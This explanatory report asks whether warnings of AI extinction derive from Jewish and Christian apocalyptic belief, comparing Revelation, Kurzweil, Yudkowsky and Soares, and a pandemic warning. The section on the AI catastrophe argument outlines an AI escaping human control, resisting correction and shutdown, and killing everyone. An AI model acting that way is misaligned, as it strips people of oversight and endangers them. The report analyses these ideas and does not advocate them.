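# Do warnings of AI extinction come from Western apocalyptic religion?

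## The claim that AI doom is a Western religious idea

Some prominent AI researchers and company heads warn that artificial intelligence could one day kill every human being. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field's current methods, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Some scholars, journalists and technologists argue that such warnings come from the old Jewish and Christian belief about the end of the world, with the theology removed and a machine in God's place. Many of them add that people who grew up among Hindu, Buddhist or Confucian ideas have no such belief, and so no such fear. This report calls the combined view the cultural-origins claim.

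Scholars were making parts of the claim well before the current AI boom. It came up again in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that the world slow AI development together. China's foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

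### The New York Times report of September 2026

Late that month Lily Kuo reported from Beijing for the New York Times on how people in China hear these warnings. The Straits Times in Singapore also ran her article, as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), with a photo caption describing AI doomsday warnings as "remote and distinctly Western" to many in China. Kuo opened by writing that computer scientists in Silicon Valley have nightmares about an unstoppable AI starting a drone war or setting off a nuclear bomb, while officials in Beijing could simply pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible.

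Kuo also interviewed Liang Fang, who heads AI safety work at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. According to Minval, a news site that summarised the article in Russian, Liang attributed the difference to the unity of heaven and humanity, a Chinese doctrine that people are an integral part of nature. Liang reasoned that everything comes from nature, including AI, so Chinese people tend to see a technology more as a companion to live alongside than as a destructive force.

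This version of Liang's statement contains nothing about Christianity or the end of the world. Kuo set it beside *Frankenstein*, the 1818 novel in which a man makes a living creature that turns on him. Jen Zhu, in *Move Like Heaven, Hold Like Earth*, contrasts the Chinese imagination with Prometheus, who stole fire from the Greek gods. Both stories are Western, but neither is Jewish or Christian scripture. The claim that this fear is Western is much less specific than the claim that it comes from Christian teaching about the end of the world.

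A few weeks later, the American science writer and novelist Annalee Newitz made the religious link explicit in New Scientist, in an article that reached Russian readers through 72news.ru's *Фантасты объяснили разницу в страхах перед ИИ в Китае и на Западе* (2026). Newitz argued that "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, repeats a Christian picture of an almighty God who rules through a class of priests, and that AI pessimists and enthusiasts quarrel like sects over what this God intends. The Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan told Newitz that Chinese tradition has no single all-powerful God and that its deities are more like powerful neighbours with official duties. The Chinese therefore picture AI as a tool, a bureaucrat, a helper or a relative, he said. He added that Americans ask who will save or condemn us, while the Chinese ask whether they will be in time for this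 industrial revolution.

There are several explanations besides religion and philosophy. One woman Kuo interviewed asked how anyone could persuade the Communist Party that something inside a computer is a threat when the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity and take away people's phones. Jie Cai, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Kuo that his field still considers AI to be at a very early stage. Chinese media reports have treated the warnings as a ploy by American firms to keep their lead, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, attributes most of the gap to Chinese companies having less computing power, which slows their progress and leads them to think the dangerous stage is a long way off. If Chan is right, the gap should shrink as Chinese models improve, even if nobody's religious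 or philosophical beliefs change.

### Eschatology, apocalypse, millenarianism and extinction

Eschatology is a religion's teaching about the end of the world, of an age, or of a person's life. For example, many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, in which God will lift chosen believers up to himself at the end of the world.

"Apocalypse" has two meanings, and writers on AI often confuse them. Scholars of religion use the word for a revelation of hidden truth, often about the end of the world. It comes from the Greek for "uncovering", and the standard example is the Book of Revelation, in which a man named John sees visions of the coming judgement. In everyday English, an apocalypse is the end of the world itself, so a zombie film is apocalyptic even though nobody in it receives a revelation.

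Millenarianism is belief in a coming, collective and total change of this world, usually soon and with superhuman help. The followers of William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. The Social Science Research Council's *the ai apocalypse* mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them from Jews, Christians and Muslims. That fits the claim that AI doom is a Western religious idea, though the editors of an English-language list will naturally find predictions from the English-speaking world first.

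Human extinction means that the human species ends permanently, as the dodo did, with no promise of anything afterwards. Miller's followers, by contrast, expected a better world after the catastrophe. Writers on AI also speak of existential risk, a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

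### The AI catastrophe argument

The case for taking AI extinction seriously runs, in outline, as follows.

1. Capability: people may build AI that is more capable than they are at the things that give humans power over the world, such as science, planning, persuasion and war.
2. Unintended aims: such a system may pursue aims that its makers did not intend.
3. Loss of control: a system with those abilities and those aims may get into a position where people can no longer correct it or switch it off.
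4. Lethal outcome: a system beyond human control may then kill everyone, either as a means to its aims or as a side effect of pursuing them.

Much of the recent alarm concerns recursive self-improvement, which could bring about both the capability and the loss of control. In this process, AI systems design better AI systems, which are then even better at designing the next ones. Chan describes the fear among American developers that this loop could speed up until humans can no longer control it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a similar warning in a post that Common Dreams covered. He said people might lose control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

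The argument depends on all four premises, so a person who rejects one of them can reject the conclusion. A person who thinks they are all possible but uncertain can estimate the probability that they all hold. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the capability premise 80 percent and each of the other three 50 percent, assuming the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

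All four premises are about machines and the people who build them. None involves God, a judgement or a group who are saved, and the argument ends at extinction, with no new world afterward. A religious inheritance might still explain why some people find a premise easy to believe, but that possibility concerns the believers and needs its own evidence.

### Four claims in one

The cultural-origins claim bundles together four claims that can be true or false separately: resemblance, descent, absence in Asia, and relevance to truth.

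At a British debate covered in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, argued that warnings of AI extinction resemble religious teachings about the end of the world. She compared the Rapture with the "technological singularity", a predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and remakes the world. In the Rapture, God lifts believers out of ordinary life, much as people in the singularity would escape their bodies by uploading their minds or merging with AI. She also saw in talk of AI doom an expectation that a new order will rise after the old one falls. Robert Geraci, another scholar of religion, has made a similar comparison at book length.

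To test for resemblance, a scholar could list the features that make a text apocalyptic before reading any AI warnings, then check whether those features appear in AI warnings but not in warnings about other dangers, such as pandemics or bank failures. The claim fails if AI warnings lack the features, or if every warning about a large danger has them. The result also depends on which AI texts the scholar chooses. Singler's parallels include the hope of uploading one's mind and the arrival of a new order, neither of which is in the four premises above, so they fit the optimists' singularity better than the extinction argument.

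Descent is the historical claim that people got the idea of AI extinction from religious sources, directly or through intermediaries. The Guardian's *God in the Machine* calls the theories of transhumanists, who want to improve the human body and mind with technology, "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology". It notes that the word "transhuman" first appeared in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, describing how Dante's flesh changes as he rises into heaven. This is thin evidence for descent. It concerns immortality, which is close to the opposite of extinction, and a shared word does not show that anyone borrowed a theory along with it.

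To confirm descent, a historian would need to trace a dated chain of people and texts from end-time belief to the first writers who argued that machines might destroy us. Showing that people without that background did not arrive at the idea by themselves would strengthen the case. Evidence that those first writers reasoned from something else, such as computing or evolution, would count against descent even if the resemblance were perfect, because similarities can arise independently, as wings did in bats and birds.

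Part of this claim is that Hindu, Buddhist, Confucian and other Asian traditions have no comparable idea of the world's destruction. This part is about religious traditions rather than geography, since hundreds of millions of Christians and Muslims live in Asia. Finding no such idea in these traditions' scriptures, commentaries and popular movements would confirm it. One influential teaching about the destruction of the world, or one large movement that expected it, would refute it. Defenders could then make the weaker claim that such ideas exist in Asia but differ in an important way, perhaps because a new world always follows. They would have to explain why that difference matters to fear of AI.

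What Chinese people now think about AI is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI dangers on 13 September 2026 that put social stability first and cyberthreats second. Catherine Thorbecke observes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay does not mention human extinction. But in the same month China released a new AI Safety Governance Framework that warned of AI's "self-accelerating trend" and raised the question of whether it could exceed human control, according to Mint's *AI race*. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a People's Daily commentator, in an interview that China Daily published in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the motto "Better slow than sorry".

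In Global Times' *AI points to the future of Earth’s civilization*, the novelist Liu Cixin is calm about a future that may belong to AI rather than humans, and still finds it meaningful. His view suggests that a culture might share the idea of humanity's end but differ in its attitude toward it.

Some of the Chinese concern clearly comes from Western writing. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on more than 60 mainland Chinese media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI, and reports that Chinese writers often summarised the essays as urgent and credible. This shows that readers without a Christian upbringing can find the argument persuasive, but not that they would have come up with it themselves.

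The claim about relevance to truth is that a religious origin gives us a reason to think the warnings are false, or at least unfounded. History alone cannot settle this claim. To confirm it, a critic would have to show that inherited religious feeling would lead the same people to issue the same warnings even if AI were harmless. The claim fails if the premises behind the warnings have support that anyone can check without sharing the background of the person who first proposed them. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by an origin that has no bearing on its truth.

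### From likeness to falsehood

A panellist at a technology conference might say, "They warn that a higher intelligence is coming to decide our fate. That's the Last Judgement. Nobody in Beijing worries about it, so you needn't either." This runs together four claims. The first is that warnings about AI resemble the Last Judgement, the second is that they descend from it, the third is that people in China don't share the worry, and the fourth is that machines won't destroy us. The panellist has given some evidence for the first claim and none for the other three.

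Showing that a warning resembles a religious story, or was influenced by one, doesn't show whether it is true. Suppose an engineer warns the people in a valley that their dam is about to burst, and a villager replies that this is Noah's flood all over again. The villager may be right, and the engineer may have had a religious upbringing, but someone still has to inspect the dam to find out whether it is safe.

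Sam Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, makes a similar argument about a hopeful forecast. When he heard Elon Musk predict that money won't matter in 2036, he first took this for economics. He then decided that it "wasn't an economic prediction at all" but a religious one, like Isaiah's vision of swords beaten into ploughshares. Whether AI will abolish money is the point at issue, but Kahn gives it only half a sentence, saying there is no particular reason to expect it. A prediction can sound religious and still be a forecast, and Musk's will be wrong if shops are still charging in 2036, regardless of its tone.

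Critics also trace the warnings to non-religious origins. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* treats the extinction story as one the AI industry has imposed, and the Chinese talk of "fear marketing" is similar. A company's interest in frightening people is a fair reason to check its warnings more carefully, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

### Explaining a way of speaking and dismissing a risk

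Some people who make the comparison do not dispute the warnings. Singler told the debate that the issue is how we describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. She wants to know why people keep describing AI's future as either salvation or annihilation, and she thinks that prophecies of doom have always served partly as moral criticism of the present. Newitz is interested in how religious imagery passes from fiction into policy, and Zhu in what each civilisation can learn from the other's stories. All three could be right about the imagery however likely or unlikely extinction is.

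Others use the comparison to dismiss the warnings. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said in 2025 that Silicon Valley's secularists are "filling the God-shaped hole in their heart with AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work). He added that religious people are the group most sceptical of the doomers, a claim that surveys could test. A Blaze Media column, *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026), quotes Sankar with approval and describes the doomers' programme as creating an evil god to save the world from it. The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) compared the warnings to fiction instead, dismissing murderous software as the sort of thing "you see in the movies".

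Steven Croft, the former Anglican bishop of Oxford, who shared the platform with Singler, argued that people must not dismiss the dangers of AI because the language about them sounds like prophecy. He had raised AI in the House of Lords and, according to The Korea Daily, complained that political leaders had failed for a decade to take the warnings seriously.

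## Comparing AI extinction scenarios with Jewish and Christian apocalypses

Much of the academic writing on AI and apocalyptic religion builds on the work of Robert Geraci, a religious studies scholar. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same features in popular science books about robots and AI. But those books look forward to superhuman machines, so a comparison based on them may not fit people who think such machines will kill us.

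### Geraci's three marks

Geraci's ancient evidence comes from the letters of Paul, the Book of Revelation, and Jewish works such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, which most churches leave out of the Bible. His modern evidence comes mainly from *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

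The alienation in the ancient texts comes from living in a world that evil seems to govern. The texts date from the second century BCE to the first century CE, when Greeks and then Romans ruled Israel. In 1 Enoch, the righteous complain, "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail." For Moravec and Kurzweil, the alienation comes from the limits of the human body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst part of a person's death.

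In Revelation, God replaces the old heaven and earth with new ones, while in the robotics books, technology transforms the world in two stages. Intelligent machines first make life on earth comfortable. Then minds running on computers spread through space and turn the universe into one thinking machine, which Moravec called the Mind Fire. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, extend the parallel to the two stages, since in Revelation Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the new creation.

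Paul taught that the dead would rise in purified bodies that cannot decay. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to copy their minds into machines, and to bring back the dead by simulating them closely enough. These ideas match only loosely. Geraci himself notes that most apocalyptic believers objected to sinful human bodies, not to having a body, whereas Kurzweil thinks a virtual body is enough for someone in a virtual world. Kevin Warwick, a British robotics researcher whom Geraci also cites, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

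Geraci developed the comparison in a book, also called *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), for which he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online virtual world. In the book, he concluded that these authors' promises are "almost identical" to those of the Jewish and Christian traditions, a line that Ali (2019) quotes in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*.

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) argues that the ideas of Apocalyptic AI had spread well beyond their authors, and that they result from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts through hobby websites and found that 30 percent had read at least one book presenting these ideas. But this doesn't show that they believed what they read, and people who answer a survey on a hobby site aren't a random sample. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute,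 where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed such claims before. IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers, ran a special report on the Singularity in 2008, and nearly all its contributors thought a machine equal to the human brain was centuries away at the earliest.

Moravec and Kurzweil are also very optimistic. Moravec expected little trouble from hostile machines, because "antisocial software would sell poorly". Some of the other writers Geraci cites were gloomier. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, wrote a book about a coming war over whether to build godlike machines. Geraci cites him mostly for beliefs he shares with the optimists, such as that the change is inevitable and morally good.

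By Geraci's own definition, a forecast in which everyone dies and nothing good follows is eschatological, meaning it concerns last things, but not apocalyptic. In a later book, which ThePrint excerpted as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he argues that the Hollywood films people call apocalyptic are really eschatological, because they show the end of the old times without the start of new ones. Apocalyptic believers, he writes, are "fundamentally optimistic".

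### Singler's comparison and Croft's reply

Beth Singler's comparison also covers the extinction stories. In her parallel between the Rapture and the Singularity, superintelligence and digital technology replace God as saviour, according to The Korea Daily's account of the 2026 debate. In talk of AI doom, she sees a new order that arises after machines have broken up the old one, just as the new age in an apocalypse begins only after the old world has ended.

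Singler's parallel holds if people survive the collapse of their institutions and build something else. If everyone dies, only machines are left in the new order. Moravec, who thought of robots as our "mind children", might have counted that as a happy ending, but people who warn of extinction think it is the disaster.

Steven Croft replied that religious language doesn't make the risks unreal. He pointed out that companies and governments are already putting AI into warfare, health care and education faster than the public can discuss it, that Britain has changed governments and prime ministers too often for Parliament to keep its attention on the subject, and that AI companies keep having to revise their own forecasts. These are good reasons to take AI seriously, but they aren't evidence of extinction in particular, because an army can do terrible things even with AI that it fully controls.

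Croft's logical point doesn't depend on his examples, and it also applies to some writers on the other side. In his essay for the Social Science Research Council, the writer Ruby Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The similarities alone can't support that conclusion. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, also treats the likeness as a reason for doubt when he remarks that prophetic books have a poor record of producing apocalypses. But he gives a separate reason too: going from software that answers email to godlike machines is a very large step. Engineers can check that claim, and their assessment may change as the machines improve.

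### Revelation, the Singularity, extinction and a pandemic

The best-known text to check for these features is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. The book argues with great confidence that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone while pursuing them. It says nobody can control what AI systems will end up wanting, because companies train them instead of designing them part by part. The middle of the book tells a story about an invented AI called Sable, presented as one of many ways extinction could happen.

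We also need a warning about a different danger as a control. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of experts and officials convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk*. The board warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and listed seven urgent actions for governments. The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared about three months later.

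| Feature | Book of Revelation | Kurzweil's Singularity | Yudkowsky and Soares | Pandemic warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation of hidden truth | Yes: an angel shows John visions | No: Kurzweil extends trends in computing | No: the authors argue from how AI training works | No: the board argues from past outbreaks |
| Agent of judgment | Yes: God judges the dead | None | None: the AI kills without judging | None |
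| Moral dualism | Yes: the Lamb against the beast | Partly: mind is good and the body holds it back | No: the AI is indifferent to us, not wicked | No |
| An elect who escape | Yes: those whose names are in the book of life | Partly: those who live long enough to upload | None: everyone dies | None |
| Imminence | Yes: "the time is near" | Yes: about 2045 | Partly: perhaps soon, but the authors give no date | Partly: it could start at any time |
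| Certainty | Yes: these things "must" happen | Yes: progress makes it inevitable | Only if someone builds the AI | Partly: more outbreaks will come, but their size is unknown |
| A better world afterwards | Yes: a new heaven and a new earth | Yes: immortal minds fill the universe | No | No |
| Can people prevent the end? | No | No | Yes: by not building the AI | Yes, or limit it: by preparing |

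The entries for other Jewish and Christian apocalypses would be much the same as those in the Revelation column. In 4 Ezra, for example, an angel tells the seer that God measured out the times in advance.

The Singularity matches Revelation in four of the eight rows: the event is near, it is certain, people can't stop it, and life afterwards is far better. It partly matches in two more. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario doesn't fully match Revelation in any row, and its entry is close to the pandemic's in all eight.

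The largest difference between the hopeful version and the extinction version is that only the hopeful one promises a better world. In a Guardian memoir, a former transhumanist who grew up in a church whose pastors kept announcing new dates for the Rapture describes carrying Kurzweil's book everywhere like "a secret gospel". The book promised her a body that would never decay and an earthly paradise. Yudkowsky and Soares promise neither. Noreen Herzfeld, who studies the ethics of technology at an American seminary, says in Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zeka 'kıyamet' senaryolarına dahil edildi* that talk of the end times flourishes in periods of great change because it lets people feel that the upheaval is part of God's plan rather than random. A warning that an indifferent machine may kill everyone doesn't give people that comfort.

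The hopeful version also has something like an elect. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, writes that Kurzweil takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day to avoid dying just before the machines arrive. The match is only partial, because Kurzweil also hopes that future machines will bring back people who died too early, whether or not they believed that this would happen.

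The last row of the table matters most for what a reader should do. John's readers can repent, and Christ threatens some of their churches with punishment if they don't, but nothing they do will prevent the end. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to get governments to agree on a worldwide ban. The Bible does contain warnings of that kind, though not in Revelation. In the Book of Jonah, a prophet announces that the city of Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people change their ways, and God spares them. An extinction warning is more like Jonah's than like John's, as are pandemic warnings and notices that a bridge is unsafe.

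A critic could fairly dispute the entry for certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares are much surer of their conclusion than the pandemic board was, and their book's title sounds like a prophecy even though it begins with "if". Other people who warn of extinction are less sure. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than ten percent, according to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*. That is frightening, but it leaves an almost 90 percent chance that it won't happen, while John gives no odds.

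A better defence of the comparison is that many of the people who fear that AI will kill us also think that AI with the right aims would bring extraordinary abundance. Yudkowsky's own institute was once called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Together, extinction and abundance look a lot like hell and heaven. Ali similarly observes that people present AI both as a threat to humanity's existence and as the way to an earthly paradise.

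This is a real resemblance, and the pandemic warning has nothing like it. But in Revelation both outcomes happen, and each person goes either to the new Jerusalem or to the lake of fire, while in the AI version everyone meets the same outcome. If the machines kill us, the people who gave the warnings die along with the people who dismissed them. The extinction argument also doesn't depend on the hopeful half, since someone can think that AI would never bring paradise and still think that it might kill everyone.

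### Choosing the features afterwards

The most common mistake in these comparisons is to read both texts first, then list whatever they have in common and present it as a discovery. Any two long texts about the future will share something, so a writer who counts the matches and leaves out the mismatches will always find a resemblance.

Thelot's essay is a useful example because it clearly divides stories of the end into six steps: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue by a higher power, and a utopia. To fit AI into this scheme, he takes the flawed human body and the digital paradise from the optimists, and the threat to survival from the doomers. The result is a complete apocalypse, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't tell that whole story.

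*A World at Risk* fits the six steps nearly as well. The flawed world is one in which governments panic during an outbreak and neglect the problem afterwards. The board supplies the prophecy, Ebola and SARS are the trials, and the threat is 80 million deaths, though that is well short of extinction. Scientists with a vaccine can be the higher power, since Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. The utopia is the one loose fit, as the board promised only a world better prepared for the next disease. The pandemic report also has a link to Revelation that the AI book lacks, because plague is one of the ways the fourth horseman kills a quarter of the earth.

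Another sign of the same mistake is that these comparisons give AI different roles. In Singler's, AI takes God's place as saviour. In Thelot's, it is often the Antichrist, the deceiver who gains power before Christ returns to defeat him. According to Cumhuriyet, some American Christians who talk about AI and the end times identify AI with the second beast of Revelation, a false prophet who leads people to worship the Antichrist. If saviour, deceiver and false prophet all count as matches, it is hard to think of a powerful AI that wouldn't match some apocalyptic figure.

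Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, also discusses an AI that judges people, Roko's Basilisk. A user called Roko proposed it on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded. Roko imagined a future superintelligence that tortures everyone who heard about it and didn't help to build it, because it wants to have existed sooner. Epstein calls this "AI hell", which is a fair description because the scenario has a judge, a damned group and a demand for converts. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario has none of these.

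Yudkowsky banned discussion of the Basilisk, saying that the post had done some readers "actual psychological damage". Some people on the forum evidently took the idea seriously enough to suffer from it, which supports Epstein's view that religious patterns turn up among people who reject religion. But the Basilisk doesn't show that extinction warnings contain a last judgment, because it isn't an extinction warning. The imagined AI's purpose is to help humanity, and it threatens people in order to start helping sooner.

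Definitions can cause the same trouble. Ali uses "apocalypticism" for the belief that the world will end very soon, usually through some catastrophe, and his examples include nuclear war, biotechnology, climate change and AI. Under that definition, a warning that AI will soon cause human extinction is apocalyptic, but so is a physicist's warning that nuclear war is about to destroy the world. The label therefore doesn't identify anything particular to AI.

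A superhuman power that decides humanity's fate appears in Revelation and the AI book but not in the pandemic report. A critic might want to add this row to the table, but it wouldn't be good evidence of religious influence, because any warning about superhuman AI has to mention something superhuman. In the same way, a warning about a volcano has to mention fire from above, which is also how God destroyed Sodom. The row would be good evidence if the extinction writers gave the AI godlike qualities that their argument doesn't need, such as moral authority or a right to be worshipped. Yudkowsky and Soares don't do this, unlike Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who registered a church for the worship of an AI godhead.

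Besides fixing the list of features in advance, a researcher could ask readers who don't know what the study is about to score passages from AI books, pandemic reports, climate warnings and ancient apocalypses. The names of gods, machines and diseases would be blanked out. If the AI extinction passages still scored as more apocalyptic than the other modern warnings, the critic's choice of examples alone wouldn't explain the resemblance. A historian would still have to find out whether anyone had borrowed the idea from religion.

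## Testing whether AI extinction ideas descend from Christianity

To show that the idea of AI extinction descends from Christianity, a historian needs to document a route from one to the other and identify a specific idea that passed along it. A specific shared idea is better evidence of borrowing than a general one, just as the same strange mistake in two pupils' work is better evidence of copying than the same right answer. The borrowing also has to explain something that independent invention doesn't. Anyone who knows that people have wiped out other animals could work out, without drawing on Christianity, that something cleverer than people might wipe us out.

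Philosophers fought over similar standards in the twentieth century, when they argued about whether the modern belief in progress came from Christianity.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that modern thinkers took their view of history from Christianity and then turned it against Christianity. He had in mind writers such as Voltaire, Hegel and Marx, who expected history to move towards a goal. In *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, he contrasted this expectation with the Greek view that states grow and decay in cycles, like living things. The historian Polybius, for example, admired the Roman general Scipio for remarking, after the fall of Carthage, that Rome would one day meet the same fate. Jews and Christians instead believed in a single story that would end in judgement and salvation. Löwith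 thought that people who hope for a better world still think this way, even if they no longer believe in God.

He could document at least one step of the route. In 1681 the French bishop Bossuet published a history of the world, from the creation to Charlemagne, in which God directs events. Voltaire had this book constantly in mind when he wrote his own history, which starts where Bossuet stopped and replaces God's will with human reason.

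Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in 1966 with a book published in English as *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983). He took his standard of proof from property law. In 1803 German princes took over a great deal of church land, and "secularization" was the name for that kind of transfer. A church that wanted its land back would have to identify the land, show that it was the original owner, and prove that someone had taken it. Blumenberg asked historians to do the same for ideas. He thought they had become careless, and he collected examples of scholars describing university exams as a secularized Last Judgement and the dandy as a descendant of the Christian saint.

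Blumenberg argued that the idea of progress fails this test. In Christian teaching the end breaks into history from outside, whereas progress comes from what people do within history. By the time the idea of progress arose, Christians looked ahead to the last things with more dread than hope, and he couldn't see how that expectation could have turned into a belief in progress. He instead traced the idea to changes in astronomy, science and literature. Astronomers had found they could measure more accurately by comparing observations made far apart in time. Scientists who rejected Aristotle's authority had found that a shared method let each generation add to the work of the last. Writers had stopped treating ancient literature as a permanent standard they could never equal.

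Löwith asked in return why the Greeks never produced a philosophy of history, if Christianity wasn't responsible. Blumenberg conceded that Christians, by claiming to know the plan of all history, had led people to expect an answer to the question of where history was going. He argued that when modern thinkers gave up the Christian answer, they still felt obliged to provide one, so they stretched the modest idea of progress into a law of history. He called this "reoccupation" because a new idea moves into a position that an old one has left empty.

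Philosophers still disagree about whether Löwith or Blumenberg was right. In *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*, Detlaf defends Löwith against the charge that he assumed a Christian core that stays fixed through every change. In *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, Gordon (2019) wants to build on Blumenberg's work but thinks he made errors of his own.

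### Two ways to read AI extinction

A follower of Löwith could plausibly look for a Christian inheritance in how people talk about the stakes. Writers on existential risk often say that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would cut off an immense future, and people may find this natural because they have inherited the belief that history has a destination. Polybius, by contrast, expected every state to end and advised his readers to be moderate. But this argument concerns how bad extinction would be, not whether AI could cause it, and most people would think the deaths of eight billion people bad enough without any view about the distant future.

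In *The Prophet and the Algorithm*, the philosopher Mikhail Minakov calls AI researchers' talk of existential threats "eschatological thinking in computational dress", because it assumes that history can end and that our choices now decide how. He finds the same thinking in climate science. But history can end for any species that can die out, and a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking before it's too late also thinks that present choices matter. Minakov also suggests that people may imagine the end for reasons deeper than religious influence, such as knowing that they will die and wanting their lives to make sense as stories. If so, people in any culture could arrive at such ideas, which weakens the case that warnings of AI extinction descend from Christianity.

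Blumenberg's requirements are hard for the AI version to meet. An AI catastrophe would come from the work of engineers, so on his distinction between outside and inside it is closer to progress than to the Last Judgement. He also requires that the idea belonged to Christianity first, but Greek philosophers described worlds that burned up and began again, and Minakov says that Zoroastrians in ancient Iran may have produced the first full eschatology. This requirement may be too strict, since Christians could have passed on an idea they had taken from somebody else. Blumenberg saw this difficulty and suggested that it might be more accurate to ask whether the idea is highly specific to Christianity. The idea that everyone could die is not.

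His notion of reoccupation fits better. People still ask how the human story will end, and AI is now one of the answers. An article in The Conversation examined 9,380 pieces from three American newspapers, published between 1980 and 2023, that used "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in connection with nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war dominated until the end of the Cold War, and climate change took over in the 2000s. AI was practically absent until 2015 but overtook nuclear war in 2023. Christianity can explain where the journalists got the word, but recent advances in AI explain much better why they started using it for AI when they did.

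### From Christian hope to transhumanism

Besides the comparison examined in the last section, Robert Geraci makes a historical claim. He argues that science's promise of salvation has its roots in Christian theology, and that robotics and AI researchers adopted the outlook of American Christians who expected a better world after the final conflict. He thinks they combined this outlook with the technologies of science fiction. This would be a real line of descent, but his evidence for the last step is mostly the similarity itself and how common apocalyptic belief is in Western culture.

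The evidence is firmer for an earlier step, Christianity's influence on modern science. The English philosopher Francis Bacon, who died in 1626, believed that humanity lost both its innocence and its dominion over nature in Adam's fall. He wrote that religion could repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. O'Donnell (2016) cites the historian Peter Harrison's argument that this idea of recovering dominion shaped the birth of modern science. This evidence is firmer because the idea is specifically Christian and a known author connected it to science in writing. But Bacon passed on the hope that people would control nature, while the AI extinction argument is about people losing control of something they made.

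Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox librarian in Moscow who died in 1903, took the hope much further. He taught that humanity had a duty to use science to raise all the dead and to settle other worlds. The young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, later a pioneer of rocket theory, studied in Fedorov's library. Both men saw that humanity would have to leave Earth to survive in the long run, according to Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020). Fedorov supports the case for Christian descent because he was a devout Christian who worried early about the survival of the species. But he saw nature as the threat and expected technology to save humanity from it.

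Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and fossil hunter, taught that evolution was drawing human minds together towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. His friend Julian Huxley, an English biologist, wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book. Huxley also popularised the word "transhumanism", which became the movement's name, in a 1957 essay. Their friendship is a personal connection between Christian thought about the end of the world and transhumanism, but Huxley was not a Christian and had his own reasons for wanting to improve the species.

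Several scholars conclude that transhumanism is partly Christian in origin. Baggot (2024), in *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*, says it borrows heavily from orthodox Christianity and Christian heresies. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, calls it Christian ideology that has survived without its openly religious parts. But the wish to live forever is older than Christianity. Even a Christian discussion paper, ISCAST's *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), begins its history of the quest for immortality with the Epic of Gilgamesh, a Mesopotamian poem about a king who tries to escape death.

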